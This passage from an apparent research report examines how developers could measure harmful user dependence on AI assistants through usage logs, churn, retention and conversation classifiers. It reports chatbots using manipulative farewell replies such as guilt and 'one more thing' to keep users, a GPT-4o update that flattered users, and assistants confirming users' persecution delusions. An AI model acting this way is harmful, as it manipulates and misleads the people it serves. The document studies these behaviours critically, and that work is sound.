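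The evidence that people return soon after quitting comes from their own accounts. Teenagers quoted in *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) described quitting Character.AI and coming back days or weeks later. A return after a usage limit is weaker evidence of dependence, because the company imposed the break and the person may never have wanted to stop. Repeatedly overriding a limit they had set themselves would be stronger evidence.

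The evidence on how long people have used AI is mixed. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people with older accounts, regardless of their daily use, but Milton's two groups had started using chatbots at similar times. Account age may help identify people at risk, but it can't serve as a training cost because it rises at the same rate whatever the assistant does.

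Topics may broaden as people come to rely on an assistant. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) analysed chat histories that 300 people had requested from OpenAI under European data protection law. They measured the variety of each person's topics with Shannon diversity, $-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$, where $p_k$ is the share of conversations on topic $k$. The average rose from about 1.0 in May 2024 to 1.7 by mid-2025, which is equivalent to going from about three equally common topics to between five and six. They suggest that the rise may reflect growing dependence, and Milton's participants also described dependent people as using chatbots for everything. But the rise followed the release of GPT-4o, so people may have found more uses for a better model. A developer should test for both increases and decreases in topic variety.

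Vecchione's participants often drifted into emotional use without noticing. Such drift is common and can reverse, so one emotional conversation is weak evidence of dependence. In *Digital Companionship* (2025), about a third of the ChatGPT users found emotional support while using it mainly for productivity, often after a major change in their lives. One man had started by asking for medical advice after his son was diagnosed with a chronic condition. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that 47.8% of people who shared their chat histories and did not mainly want companionship had still had at least one companion-like conversation. Some people in *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) stopped needing a chatbot once a difficult period had passed.

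A sustained rise in the share of emotional conversations would be a better marker, though switching to voice can also raise that share. In Karnam's data, people treated ChatGPT as a companion in 35.2% of spoken turns and 13.7% of others, so someone who starts talking aloud may appear to be growing dependent. Practical use can also carry risk. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, emotional dependence rose more steeply with time spent in non-personal conversations than in open-ended ones.

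### OpenAI's analysis of ChatGPT

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues at OpenAI and MIT looked for emotional use in more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations. They concentrated on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud in real time. Each day, they added the 1,000 people who had sent the most voice messages to a heavy-user group and kept them in it for the rest of the study. They compared this group with a random sample of voice users.

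To protect privacy, nobody read the conversations. A language model answered up to 25 questions about each one, and the team kept only the answers, about 36 million in all. These questions are called classifiers. Five broad ones cover loneliness, vulnerability, self-esteem, problematic use and possible dependence. If the answer to a broad question is yes, the model goes on to the narrower questions linked to it. There are 20 of these:

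- Twelve concern the user's messages, such as whether the user is distressed when the chatbot is unavailable.
- Six concern the assistant's messages, such as whether it calls the user "honey".
- Two concern an exchange between them, such as whether they adopt a title like "girlfriend".

Most conversations have little emotional content, so the model can usually stop after the broad questions. A user's score on each classifier is the share of their conversations for which the answer is yes.

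Long conversations can distort these scores. In a related analysis of Fang's trial, the model checked messages one at a time, and a single yes was enough to mark the whole conversation. If the model wrongly answers yes for 1% of messages, it will mark about 10% of 10-message conversations but 63% of 100-message ones. Heavy users have longer conversations, so they would look more emotional even if they were not. Phang and colleagues tested a correction, which calculates the chance that a random sample of $K$ messages would include at least one yes:

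$$
\text{adjusted score}=1-\frac{\binom{N-m}{K}}{\binom{N}{K}}
$$

Here $N$ is the number of messages checked and $m$ is the number marked yes. With one yes in 100 messages and $K=10$, the score is 0.1 instead of 1. The correction lowered the heaviest users' scores somewhat but did not change the overall pattern. In the main ChatGPT analysis, the model classified each conversation as a whole, which avoids adding up errors from separate messages. Longer conversations still give it more chances to make errors.

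Heavy users triggered every classifier more often than the random sample did. The team then examined about 6,000 heavy users whose conversations were mostly in English. Most rarely or never triggered most classifiers, but a few triggered some classifiers in more than half of their conversations.

The team followed these heavy users over three months. For each person with at least 14 days of use, they fitted a straight line to the daily share of conversations that triggered each classifier. Most lines were flat or sloped down, and a few rose. Some of the decline may come from how people were selected, because they joined the group on a day of exceptional use and more ordinary days usually follow. The team also could not tell whether a rise came from ChatGPT's behaviour or from events in the person's life.

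A pop-up survey of 11 questions received 4,076 replies, 1,743 of them from heavy users. Heavy users were only slightly more likely than others to call ChatGPT a friend. Among about 400 heavy users whose survey answers were compared with classifier results, those who called ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often. This suggests that the classifiers detect something users recognise in themselves, but the survey did not measure harmful dependence, so the comparison does not show that the classifiers detect it.

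The classifiers could also lead a developer to blame the wrong feature. In a preliminary sample of 398,707 conversations, most classifiers triggered between 3 and 10 times as often in voice as in text. But in Fang's trial, which assigned people to voice or text at random, voice users did not clearly show more emotional behaviour. People who want emotional conversations probably choose voice, so a penalty based on the preliminary sample would penalise the voice feature for a difference it may not cause.

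### Why people use an assistant, and how often

Phang and colleagues found that total usage time predicted emotional use better than anything else they examined. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, compared how often people used AI with what they used it for. They resurveyed 114 of the 149 people from Chandra's five-week experiment a year later.

At the end of the experiment, participants rated escape, company, entertainment and practical help as reasons for using AI. A year later, they reported how often they used AI, whether they used it to manage feelings or overcome difficulties, and how problematic their use had become. Problematic use correlated at 0.69 with emotional use and 0.44 with frequency of use.

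The researchers then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two variables passes through a third. People one standard deviation higher in overall motivation scored 0.58 standard deviations higher on emotional use a year later. With motivation held constant, each additional standard deviation of emotional use was associated with a problematic use score 0.55 higher. Multiplying 0.58 by 0.55 gives an indirect effect of 0.32 (95% range 0.21 to 0.44), or 60% of the total link between motivation and problematic use. The same calculation for frequency gives 0.10 (0.04 to 0.16), or 18%. Emotional use also accounted for more of the link among people who had wanted practical help.

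Emotional use is the better marker in this comparison, but its advantage is probably exaggerated. The problematic use scale includes turning to AI to relieve anxiety or helplessness, which overlaps with emotional use. Participants also reported emotional use, frequency and problematic use in the same survey, so the study did not track whether anyone drifted from practical to emotional use before a problem appeared.

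The outcome also falls short of harmful dependence. The researchers left out the scale's question about failed attempts to cut down because it overlapped with another scale in the survey. Only seven people scored above the midpoint for problematic use.

### Attachment style and wording

The wording of messages can contain information that the amount of use does not. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?*, surveyed 168 ChatGPT users aged 18 to 25 about their close relationships. People high in attachment anxiety, who fear abandonment and want a lot of reassurance, reported more emotional engagement with ChatGPT and more trust in it, but were not significantly more worried about relying on it too heavily. A developer who waits for such users to express concern might therefore respond too late.

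The researchers had usable chat histories for 105 of these people and analysed 19,930 short messages. Attachment anxiety correlated with the use of emotional words (0.31) and of words such as "I" and "me" (0.28), but barely with the number of messages (0.05). Most of the messages the team read from highly anxious users were still practical, and 59% were requests for technical or homework help.

A correlation of 0.31 means that wording accounts for only about 10% of the variation in attachment style, so it is a poor guide to any one person's style. An anxious attachment style may make someone more vulnerable, but it is not itself a harm, and the person probably had it long before using ChatGPT. A training cost should include wording only if it predicts later harm.

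### Turning markers into a score

A developer can combine the markers in four steps.

1. **Compare each user with their own past.** Let $x_{ikt}$ be the value of marker $k$ for user $i$ in month $t$, and $\bar x_{ik}$ that user's average over some earlier months. Let $d_{kt}$ be the average change among all users since then, and $s_{ik}$ the amount by which this user's value normally varies. The adjusted marker is

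$$
z_{ikt}=\frac{x_{ikt}-\bar x_{ik}-d_{kt}}{s_{ik}} .
$$

2. **Fit the markers to survey outcomes.** The outcome should be harmful dependence itself. A simple model estimates the probability $p_i$ that a user who was not dependent at one survey will be by the next:

$$
\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}=\beta_0+\sum_k\beta_k z_{ik} .
$$

The markers should come from the months before the second survey, so that the score predicts harm instead of describing it afterwards.

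3. **Test the score on later months.** A new model or feature can change how everyone uses the assistant, and a score that worked in spring may fail by autumn.

4. **Test it on new users.** If the same people appear in both the training and test data, the model can do well by recognising their habits.

Suppose a nurse on night shifts usually has 60% of her conversations at night, varying by about 8 points from month to month, and this month has 62%. A student usually has 5%, varying by 5 points, and this month has 35%. The average user's share has risen by 1 point. The nurse's adjusted marker is (62 − 60 − 1) / 8, or about 0.1, and the student's is (35 − 5 − 1) / 5, or 5.8. A fixed threshold of 40% would have flagged the nurse but not the student.

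Someone who was already dependent during the earlier months will show little change, so the model should also include each marker's current level.

Sehgal and colleagues found many clear differences between people with and without moderate depression symptoms, but their best language model for telling them apart was only slightly better than chance on new users. Given one person from each group, it would rank them correctly about 59% of the time. Of the people it flagged, 34% had symptoms, compared with 25% of all participants, and it missed about half of those with symptoms. They conclude that such a model is too weak for screening. Averaging its results over thousands of users could still be useful, provided its errors don't change when the assistant does.

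### Why volume alone is a poor cost

Heavy use is some evidence of harmful dependence. In the earlier example, 150 of the 200 harmfully dependent users were among the 1,000 heaviest users. But a developer who penalized the model for each of those 1,000 users would be wrong about 850 of them and miss the other 50 dependent users. The student who uses an assistant for an hour a night and misses morning classes could easily be among those 50.

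An assistant could also lower the cost without helping anyone, by giving curt answers, refusing long tasks or becoming less useful to a blind user who relies on it all day. Dependent users might be the last to leave, because they find it hardest to stop using it.

Even measuring the volume of use takes guesswork. Phang and colleagues estimated conversation time in the trial from the gaps between messages. If the next message came within a minute, they counted the gap, and otherwise they counted 15 seconds. This method would count five minutes spent writing a painful message as 15 seconds. An assistant that gave one long answer instead of five short ones could also appear to reduce use while taking up just as much of the person's time.

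Volume is more useful as one marker among several, or as a way to choose whom to survey.

### What privacy limits and short data retention prevent

If a company deletes its logs after 30 days, it can't compare a user's fourth month with their first. It could classify each conversation before deleting it and keep only monthly totals, but it couldn't later apply a better classifier to the old conversations. If it changed classifiers, a sudden rise in signs of dependence might come from the new classifier rather than from a change in how people use the assistant.

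OpenAI's team linked its classifier results only to users' survey responses. This protects users' privacy, but a developer following the same rule couldn't check whether someone who uses the assistant at night works a night shift. One company's logs also don't show what people do on another company's assistant, so a person who hits a limit and switches appears to have taken a break. Someone who stops altogether may have recovered or switched to another assistant.

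Donated histories can go back much further. Karnam's participants had used ChatGPT over an average of 714 days. But they were volunteers, and the study required at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, which excluded people who quit early.

The score is also sensitive. Wang and colleagues warn that a company could identify users who need reassurance and put up a paywall when they need that reassurance most. A developer could reduce this risk by keeping scores away from product and marketing teams and using only group averages in training.

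Consent also limits how many survey answers a developer can link to logs. If 2% of users are harmfully dependent, a linked sample the size of OpenAI's (400 people) would include about eight cases. That is too few to fit a model with seven markers, even before the developer sets some people aside for testing.

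## Reading retention and churn

A company's logs also show who stops using its assistant. Retention is the share of users who keep using a product over a given period, and churn is the share who stop. Companies already track both, and they don't need a survey or a classifier to do it.

Retention and churn can each reflect good or bad experiences with an assistant. Some people leave because it let them down, and others because they have finished the job they needed it for. People may stay because it helps them, as it does a blind man who uses it to read his letters, or because they can't stop, like a student who has deleted the app three times.

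### How a cost on churn treats each harm

Suppose that, among the same 10,000 users, 5% of the dependent users, 50% of those with eroded trust and 15% of everyone else leave over the 90 days. These rates are guesses, but their ranking is plausible, because dependent users find it hard to leave and users who have lost trust have a reason to.

| Group | Users | Leave | Stay | Share of leavers | Share of stayers |
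|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfully dependent | 200 | 10 | 190 | 0.6% | 2.3% |
| Eroded trust | 300 | 150 | 150 | 9.5% | 1.8% |
| Neither harm | 9,500 | 1,425 | 8,075 | 89.9% | 96.0% |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 1,585 | 8,415 | 100% | 100% |

A training cost on churn would penalise eroded trust but reward dependence, because losing trust makes an unharmed user 35 percentage points more likely to leave, while becoming dependent makes them 10 points less likely to. If an assistant eroded the trust of 100 more people and made 350 more dependent, 1,585 people would still leave. A cost on retention would have the opposite fault, because the assistant could reduce it by disappointing people.

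Nine in ten users who leave have suffered neither harm. If the assistant became better at finishing people's tasks, and this raised the share of unharmed users who leave from 15% to 20%, another 475 people would leave. That is more than three times the number who left after losing trust, so a churn cost would mostly penalise the improvement.

Churn also changes who is left to study. If these rates held for two years and nobody new joined or became dependent, the dependent share of the remaining users would rise from 2% to nearly 5%. A developer who surveyed only current users could mistake this rise for growing harm.

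### When people act against their own goals

Companies often assume that people who use something more must want it more. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) examines what happens when this is false, even at a company that only wants its users to be happy. It compares such a company to a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips when the guest was hoping the bowl would go away.

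Their model, which they wrote for feeds of posts and videos, divides each user into two selves. An impulsive self reacts to the latest item. A deliberate self looks ahead and decides whether to visit at all, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as what the person really wants. The model has four quantities:

- $p$ is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the person continues automatically. Kleinberg and colleagues call this moreishness.
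- $q$ is the chance, after each item, that the deliberate self still wants more.
- $\bar v$ is the average value of an item while the deliberate self is still interested.
- $W$ is what the person could have gained by doing something else in that time.

A visit begins with the items the person wants, $1/(1-q)$ of them on average. It then continues for an average of $p/(1-p)$ items that the person doesn't want but consumes anyway. The expected benefit $S$ and length $T$ of a visit are

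$$
\mathbb{E}[S]=\frac{\bar v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p},\qquad
\mathbb{E}[T]=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}.
$$

If the expected benefit is negative, the person stays away, and both are zero. Suppose $\bar v$ is 1.5, $W$ is 1 and $q$ is 0.9, and a company gradually makes its product harder to stop using.

| Moreishness ($p$) | Average length of a visit | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 items | 5 |
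| 0.5 | 11 items | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 items | 1 |
| 0.85 | 0 (the person quits) | 0 |

The company sees visits grow longer until the user suddenly leaves. It would also see 14-item visits if it removed all moreishness and raised $q$ to about 0.93, but the benefit would then be 7 instead of 1. The company can't distinguish these two products by session length alone.

The most engaging product may not be the most beneficial, either because it is moreish or because it takes longer to deliver less, like a series of long instructional videos when one short video would do. An assistant that spreads a simple answer over six replies has the same fault. But if nothing on offer is very moreish and everything has about the same value, maximising engagement serves users nearly as well as maximising benefit.

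Counting how many people visit can reveal a problem that visit length doesn't. In one example from Kleinberg and colleagues, users' alternatives to the platform vary in quality. With their settings, raising moreishness from 0 to 0.75 lengthens the average visit from 2 items to 5 but cuts the share of people who visit from 100% to 22%. A company that measured only visitors would think the product had improved.

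This inference holds only if the deliberate self is free to stay away. The model also assumes that people can estimate what a visit is worth to them, that the mix of content stays the same, and that users don't form habits. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish moreishness from addiction, in which past use changes what a person gets from later use. The student who keeps reinstalling the app falls outside the model because he has decided to stay away and can't.

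*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) also divides the user into a deliberate self, which decides whether to engage, and an impulsive self, which decides for how long. It examines how far ahead users must look to steer an algorithm towards their own interests. Looking ahead in this way is hard for someone who has lost control of their use.

### Inferring benefit from return visits

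If people decide deliberately when to visit, a return visit should be better evidence of benefit than a long session. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) build a method on this idea in *System-2 Recommenders*. They accept that impulse can also bring people back, but assume that its effect fades sooner than the effect of benefit.

They use a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely. Earthquakes and their aftershocks are a standard example. A user's rate of visits at time $t$ is

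$$
\lambda(t)=\mu+\sum_{t'<t}\left[\alpha^{(1)}_{t'}\,\beta_1 e^{-\beta_1(t-t')}+\alpha^{(2)}_{t'}\,\beta_2 e^{-\beta_2(t-t')}\right],
\qquad \beta_2<\beta_1 .
$$

Here $\mu$ is the person's basic visiting rate and each $t'$ is the time of an earlier visit. The two $\alpha$ terms are how many extra visits an earlier visit triggers through impulse (1) and benefit (2), and they depend on what the person saw. The two $\beta$ terms are how fast these effects fade.

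Suppose a visit triggers 0.3 extra visits through each route, with $\beta_1=1$ and $\beta_2=0.05$ per day. One day later, impulse adds nearly eight times as much to the visiting rate as benefit does. After a week, benefit adds almost 40 times as much as impulse. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the timing of visits is enough to separate the two effects. A platform could then recommend whatever keeps users coming back over the long term.

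The researchers tested the method only on synthetic data generated from their own model, so the tests can't show whether real impulses fade faster than real benefits. They also say they do not model long-term addiction. If a craving lasts for months, the method would count it as a benefit, and the assistant would learn to produce more such cravings.

The method could also undervalue effective help. If one conversation solves a person's problem and they have no reason to return, their absence looks the same as indifference.

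### Retention as a target

Some companies have deliberately optimised for retention. An early example is Chai, an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai did this with GPT-J 6B, a small language model now long out of date.

Chai's main target was 30-day retention, the share of users who are active on the thirtieth day after their first conversation. This takes a month to measure, so the team trained a reward model on a quicker signal. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent another message after it. The chatbot drafted several replies (four in the early tests) and sent the one the reward model scored highest.

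The team first compared versions by conversation length, usually in 12-hour tests. Versions that beat the previous best then entered a 30-day test with at least 10,000 new users in each group. Conversations became up to 70% longer, and retention rose by more than 30% relative to the same chatbot without the reward model.

This is good evidence that a developer can raise retention by rewarding continued conversation. But the team measured only conversation length, requests for a new reply, star ratings and retention, and none of these distinguishes a person who enjoys the app from one who can't stop using it.

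A more recent system comes from Pinterest, where people browse and save images called pins. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) also found retention too slow and sparse to train on directly. They studied people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, and looked for early behaviour that predicted who would be active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. About 4% were.

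The team started with 174 measures of behaviour and expanded them to about 1,000 by combining them. Their model ranked a person who became more active above one who did not 65–70% of the time. Saving pins and following chains of related ones predicted sustained use. Some shallower behaviour, such as brief contact with many topics, seemed to predict it too, but the link reversed after the team accounted for how much each person had been shown. The team turned the useful signals into rewards and added a penalty for pins that people opened and quickly abandoned. Engagement and retention improved in randomised tests, and Pinterest now uses the system in its home feed, search and notifications.

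The Pinterest work improves on counting clicks because it checks each early signal against a later outcome. A developer could use the same procedure to find early signs of harm. But the outcome here was heavier use, so someone who went from occasional visits to harmful dependence would count as a success. People whose sessions passed 20 minutes also came back about 2.7 hours sooner than others, but the team acknowledges that this is only an association, not proof that longer sessions lead to faster returns. People who like Pinterest more, or who struggle to stop, would both stay longer and return sooner.

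### Chatbots that make it harder to leave

A chatbot can also retain users without helping them. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said something like "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 responses from each app.

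In five of the apps, 37.4% of the responses were manipulative. Some made the user feel guilty for going, some hinted at something worth staying for, and some described physically holding the user back. The rate ranged from 13.5% at Chai to 59% at PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, produced none. It focuses on wellbeing and is a public benefit corporation, which may explain the difference, though one app is weak evidence.

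The researchers then asked 1,161 adults to chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye, and randomly assigned its reply. After a neutral farewell, people sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed another 16 seconds. After "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they sent an average of 3.60 more messages and stayed another 98 seconds. The other four manipulative replies also kept people longer than the neutral one.

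People stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. In a second experiment, the "one more thing" reply made people more curious but did not increase their expected enjoyment. The reply worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes of conversation, so it doesn't depend on a long relationship. In 250 of the continued conversations from the first experiment, about three quarters of people repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were simply being polite.

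Churn would reveal these tactics only if they eventually drove people away, and a further experiment suggests that only the crude ones would. People read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, from 0 to 100.

| Reply to a goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| "One more thing" | 3.60 | 43.0 |
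| Physical restraint | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| Pressure to answer | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 70.0 |

The most effective tactic did not make people any more likely to say they would quit. A training cost on churn would probably teach a companion to stop pretending to grab people by the arm and to become more intriguing. But people were only saying what they would do with a fictional app after reading a single message, and those who have used a companion for a year may react differently.

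### Return rates and the GPT-4o update

The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users is the best-known case of a company misjudging such signals. In user tests like the one it ran before that launch, OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two answers, and "usage patterns". OpenAI did not report a return rate in its account of the episode.

The evidence on return rates comes mainly from employees who spoke to the New York Times for Hill and Valentino-DeVries's investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. According to the copy in Khaleej Times, four of them said that users preferred one candidate version of ChatGPT, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The Decoder's summary of the investigation, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, reports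 that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success for ChatGPT.

This is credible evidence that a more flattering model can have better retention, but it doesn't show how much better or that flattery was the reason. The update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and recent information, and either change could have brought people back.

Retention can influence a model even if the company leaves it out of the reward. The forum post *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them* points out that releasing only the updates that pass a retention test has a similar effect to training on retention. In the 10,000-user example, an update that makes 100 more people dependent reduces the number of users who leave from 1,585 to 1,575, while one that prevents 100 cases of dependence raises it to 1,595. A company that kept whichever version lost fewer users would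 choose the update that increases dependence. It would need about 520,000 users per version to detect the difference reliably, and the largest assistants have that many.

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to "long-term user satisfaction", as Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reports. It also committed to blocking a launch if the model behaves badly, even when user tests look good. Both changes should help, provided the company measures satisfaction by asking people rather than inferring it from whether they come back.

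### When the company changes the chatbot

Companies sometimes remove a feature or model that people are attached to. In February 2023, the companion app Replika removed erotic roleplay. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which users found colder and less flattering than its predecessor. De Freitas and colleagues analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after these two changes, according to Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues*.

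The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% after the Replika change and from 20% to 33% after the ChatGPT change. Among posts that expressed loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with phrases such as "can't cope". The researchers studied wording and did not assess anyone clinically, and people who post on these forums are probably heavier users than most.

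An update that makes an assistant less manipulative could therefore cause distress and drive people away at first. A developer who saw only the rise in churn might reverse a change that was reducing dependence. But the developer can't treat the churn as a sign of success either, because the distress is real and may itself be a harm. De Freitas recommends that companies avoid updates that change a chatbot's warmth. That would protect people who are already attached, but also preserve whatever made them dependent.

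OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, then restored it for paying subscribers after complaints. It retired the model in February 2026, citing declining traffic, though officials had also said in private that its harmful effects were hard to contain, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. Fortune (2026) reported that by then only 0.1% of ChatGPT users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used it daily. Some told the company that newer models could not replace it. Almost everyone who could easily switch had already done so, which made the usage figures look as if hardly anyone needed GPT-4o.

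### Making churn more informative

**Exit questions.** A company can ask people why they left, and add the survey question about how many answers out of 100 they expect to be correct. If 400 randomly chosen leavers from the example all answered, about 38 would have eroded trust. Scaling this up to all 1,585 leavers gives an estimate of 150, with a 95% range of roughly 105 to 195. The company should ask only after closing the account, or the questions could become another way to delay people.

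Exit questions would miss 190 of the 200 dependent users, because they haven't left. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people who stay how much time they wanted to spend and comparing that with how much they spent. In their model the difference is $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is moreishness, so someone who wanted 10 items and consumed 14 has a moreishness of 0.8. They warn against using this difference as a target to minimise, since it is zero when nobody uses the product.

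**Substitution data.** What people do after leaving often reveals more than their stated reasons for leaving, but the company's logs don't record it. A follow-up survey a month later could ask which other assistants people use, whom they turn to for help, and whether any of their needs now go unmet. A user who stopped trusting a reliable assistant and now gets no advice about her medicines has lost something, while one who switched to an equally good assistant may have lost very little.

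**Planned breaks.** Kleinberg and colleagues note that a suggested pause should have little effect on someone who still wants to continue, but gives someone who is merely hooked a chance to leave. If many people stop at the pause, the product is probably moreish. OpenAI's safety researchers proposed similar pauses for people in very long sessions, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the idea stalled for months.

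A pause like this tests one session. Testing for dependence requires a longer break, such as the 14 days without AI in the trial by Zhao and colleagues, and asking people during it whether they feel relieved or are struggling. Whether they return afterwards is ambiguous evidence on its own. Developers should also check what breaks are meant to achieve. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models interest as declining with extended use, and schedules breaks to sustain long-term engagement. That may suit users who enjoy the product, but it could prolong a dependent person's habit.

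A developer can change one behaviour for a random half of users and compare churn in the two groups. For example, when a user tries to leave, the assistant could say a plain goodbye instead of "one more thing". To learn whether leaving was good for people, the developer has to follow everyone in both groups, including those who left. If it surveyed only the people who stayed, a version that drove dependent users to a rival would appear to have reduced dependence.

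Suppose that an extra 2% of people leave after the plain goodbye, and that average wellbeing in that group, including leavers, is 0.1 points higher on the 100-point WHO-5 scale. If the plain goodbye affects wellbeing only by making people leave, the extra leavers gained an average of 0.1 / 0.02, or 5 points. That assumption is doubtful, because people who stay also receive the plain goodbye, which is kinder. With the spread of scores assumed earlier, detecting a difference of 0.1 points would also take about 500,000 survey replies in each group. Most developers would find it more practical to count new cases of dependence and eroded trust in the two groups, and to use churn to decide whom to follow up.

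## Detecting risk inside conversations with classifiers

Usage logs and retention figures show when people use an assistant, but not what they talk about. The conversations contain more direct evidence of relational harm, such as a user asking the assistant whether to shower or eat first. Phang and colleagues looked for such evidence with OpenAI classifiers, most of which gave a yes-or-no label. Other classifiers also rate how serious a risk is.

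*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used classifiers of this second kind to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic at the time, and their two co-authors were at the University of Toronto.

### Definitions and severity levels

The team wanted to find conversations that disempower people. By their definition, people are disempowered to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that are not truly their own, or act against their own values. A transcript rarely reveals what someone's values are, so the classifiers mainly rate the potential for each kind of harm:

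- **Reality distortion potential:** the conversation could give the user false beliefs, for example because the assistant confirms a delusion about a government plot.
- **Value judgement distortion potential:** the user hands moral judgements to the assistant, for example by asking whether they are a good person.
- **Action distortion potential:** the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on their values, such as what to write to a partner.

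The classifiers also rate four "amplifying factors" that the team expected to make disempowerment more likely: treating the assistant as an authority, attachment to it, reliance on it, and vulnerability, such as being in a crisis. Each of the seven scales has four levels. The reliance scale comes closest to measuring harmful dependence.

| Level | Reliance and dependency |
|---|---|
| None | The assistant is one tool among many, and the user functions normally without it |
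| Mild | The user checks it habitually or feels some discomfort without it, but still copes |
| Moderate | The user has difficulty functioning without it and is distressed when it is unavailable |
| Severe | The user cannot function without it, and other support has collapsed |

A blind man who needs an assistant to read his letters could reach the moderate level on the scale of amplifying factors without being harmed. Sharma and colleagues accept that these factors aren't harms in themselves, so a developer shouldn't use the scale alone as a training cost.

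Each scale has long written instructions. For reality distortion, severity depends on how often the problem occurs, how confidently the assistant makes false claims, whether the user pushes back and how much is at stake. Role-play doesn't count if the user knows it is fiction. Under the attachment instructions, discussing trauma or other private matters isn't enough to count a user as attached.

The team used a language model to set the boundaries between levels for the three kinds of distortion. The model generated examples for a researcher to rate and continued until it judged the boundaries clear enough.

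### A cheap screen and a stronger model

The conversations came from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations that had little relevance, such as purely technical ones, or in which the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233 conversations, 7.35% of the total. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated these on the seven scales. Where it found moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, it also looked for signs that the harm had happened.

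Opus then summarised the relevant behaviour in each conversation. The researchers automatically grouped similar summaries and had a language model describe each group without identifying anyone, so they could study patterns without reading private conversations.

To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 English conversations on all seven scales, for a total of 350 ratings. Opus matched the human exactly on 74.29% of them and came within one level on 96.29%. A classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe", so the second figure is easier to reach than it sounds. With only one labeller, the check also can't show whether other people would have agreed.

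The team checked the screen on 5,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The screen discarded 11.70% of the conversations in which Opus found moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. If a stronger model catches 90% of the harmful conversations that pass such a screen, the two together catch about 79% of all harmful conversations. The check also can't measure how many cases both models missed.

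### How common the severe cases were

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The severe rates for value judgements and actions were lower, but each was above one in 10,000. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. At these rates, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential.

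The risk was concentrated in personal topics. Opus rated about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle as having moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, and about 5% of those about health or society. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

The assistant seldom invented falsehoods and more often agreed too readily with what the user already believed. In one group of conversations, users said that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, and the assistant replied with words like "CONFIRMED". Most conversations with reality distortion potential got worse over time, because users sought agreement, received it and built on it. A developer could therefore look for a training cost that penalises unwarranted confirmation, because the assistant's replies are easier to change than the user's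 vulnerability.

These group descriptions are good evidence that severe cases exist, but the rates are less certain. The 0.076% figure represents about 1,140 conversations. If Opus had wrongly rated just 1% of the 110,233 screened conversations as severe, that would have produced about 1,100 false cases, nearly the whole reported total. In the human check, 13 of the 350 ratings were wrong by at least two levels, although some of those may have been too low. The screen also discards some real cases, so the true rate could be lower or higher. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

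### Potential and realised harm

A conversation may have high potential for harm but cause none. Sharma and colleagues compare such a conversation to a visit to a doctor, who controls the patient's treatment and much of what the patient knows about their own health. The doctor could use this control to disempower the patient, but a good doctor doesn't.

The classifiers identified realised harm by signs such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message the assistant had written. They flagged realised reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and realised action distortion in 0.018%, but no realised distortion of value judgements. Some users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Others had sent a message the assistant drafted and later said things like "it wasn't me".

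About 7,200 conversations had moderate or severe potential for reality distortion, and roughly one in ten of those showed signs of realised harm. For action distortion, the figure was about one in 50. A training cost based on potential would therefore mostly penalise conversations with no visible harm.

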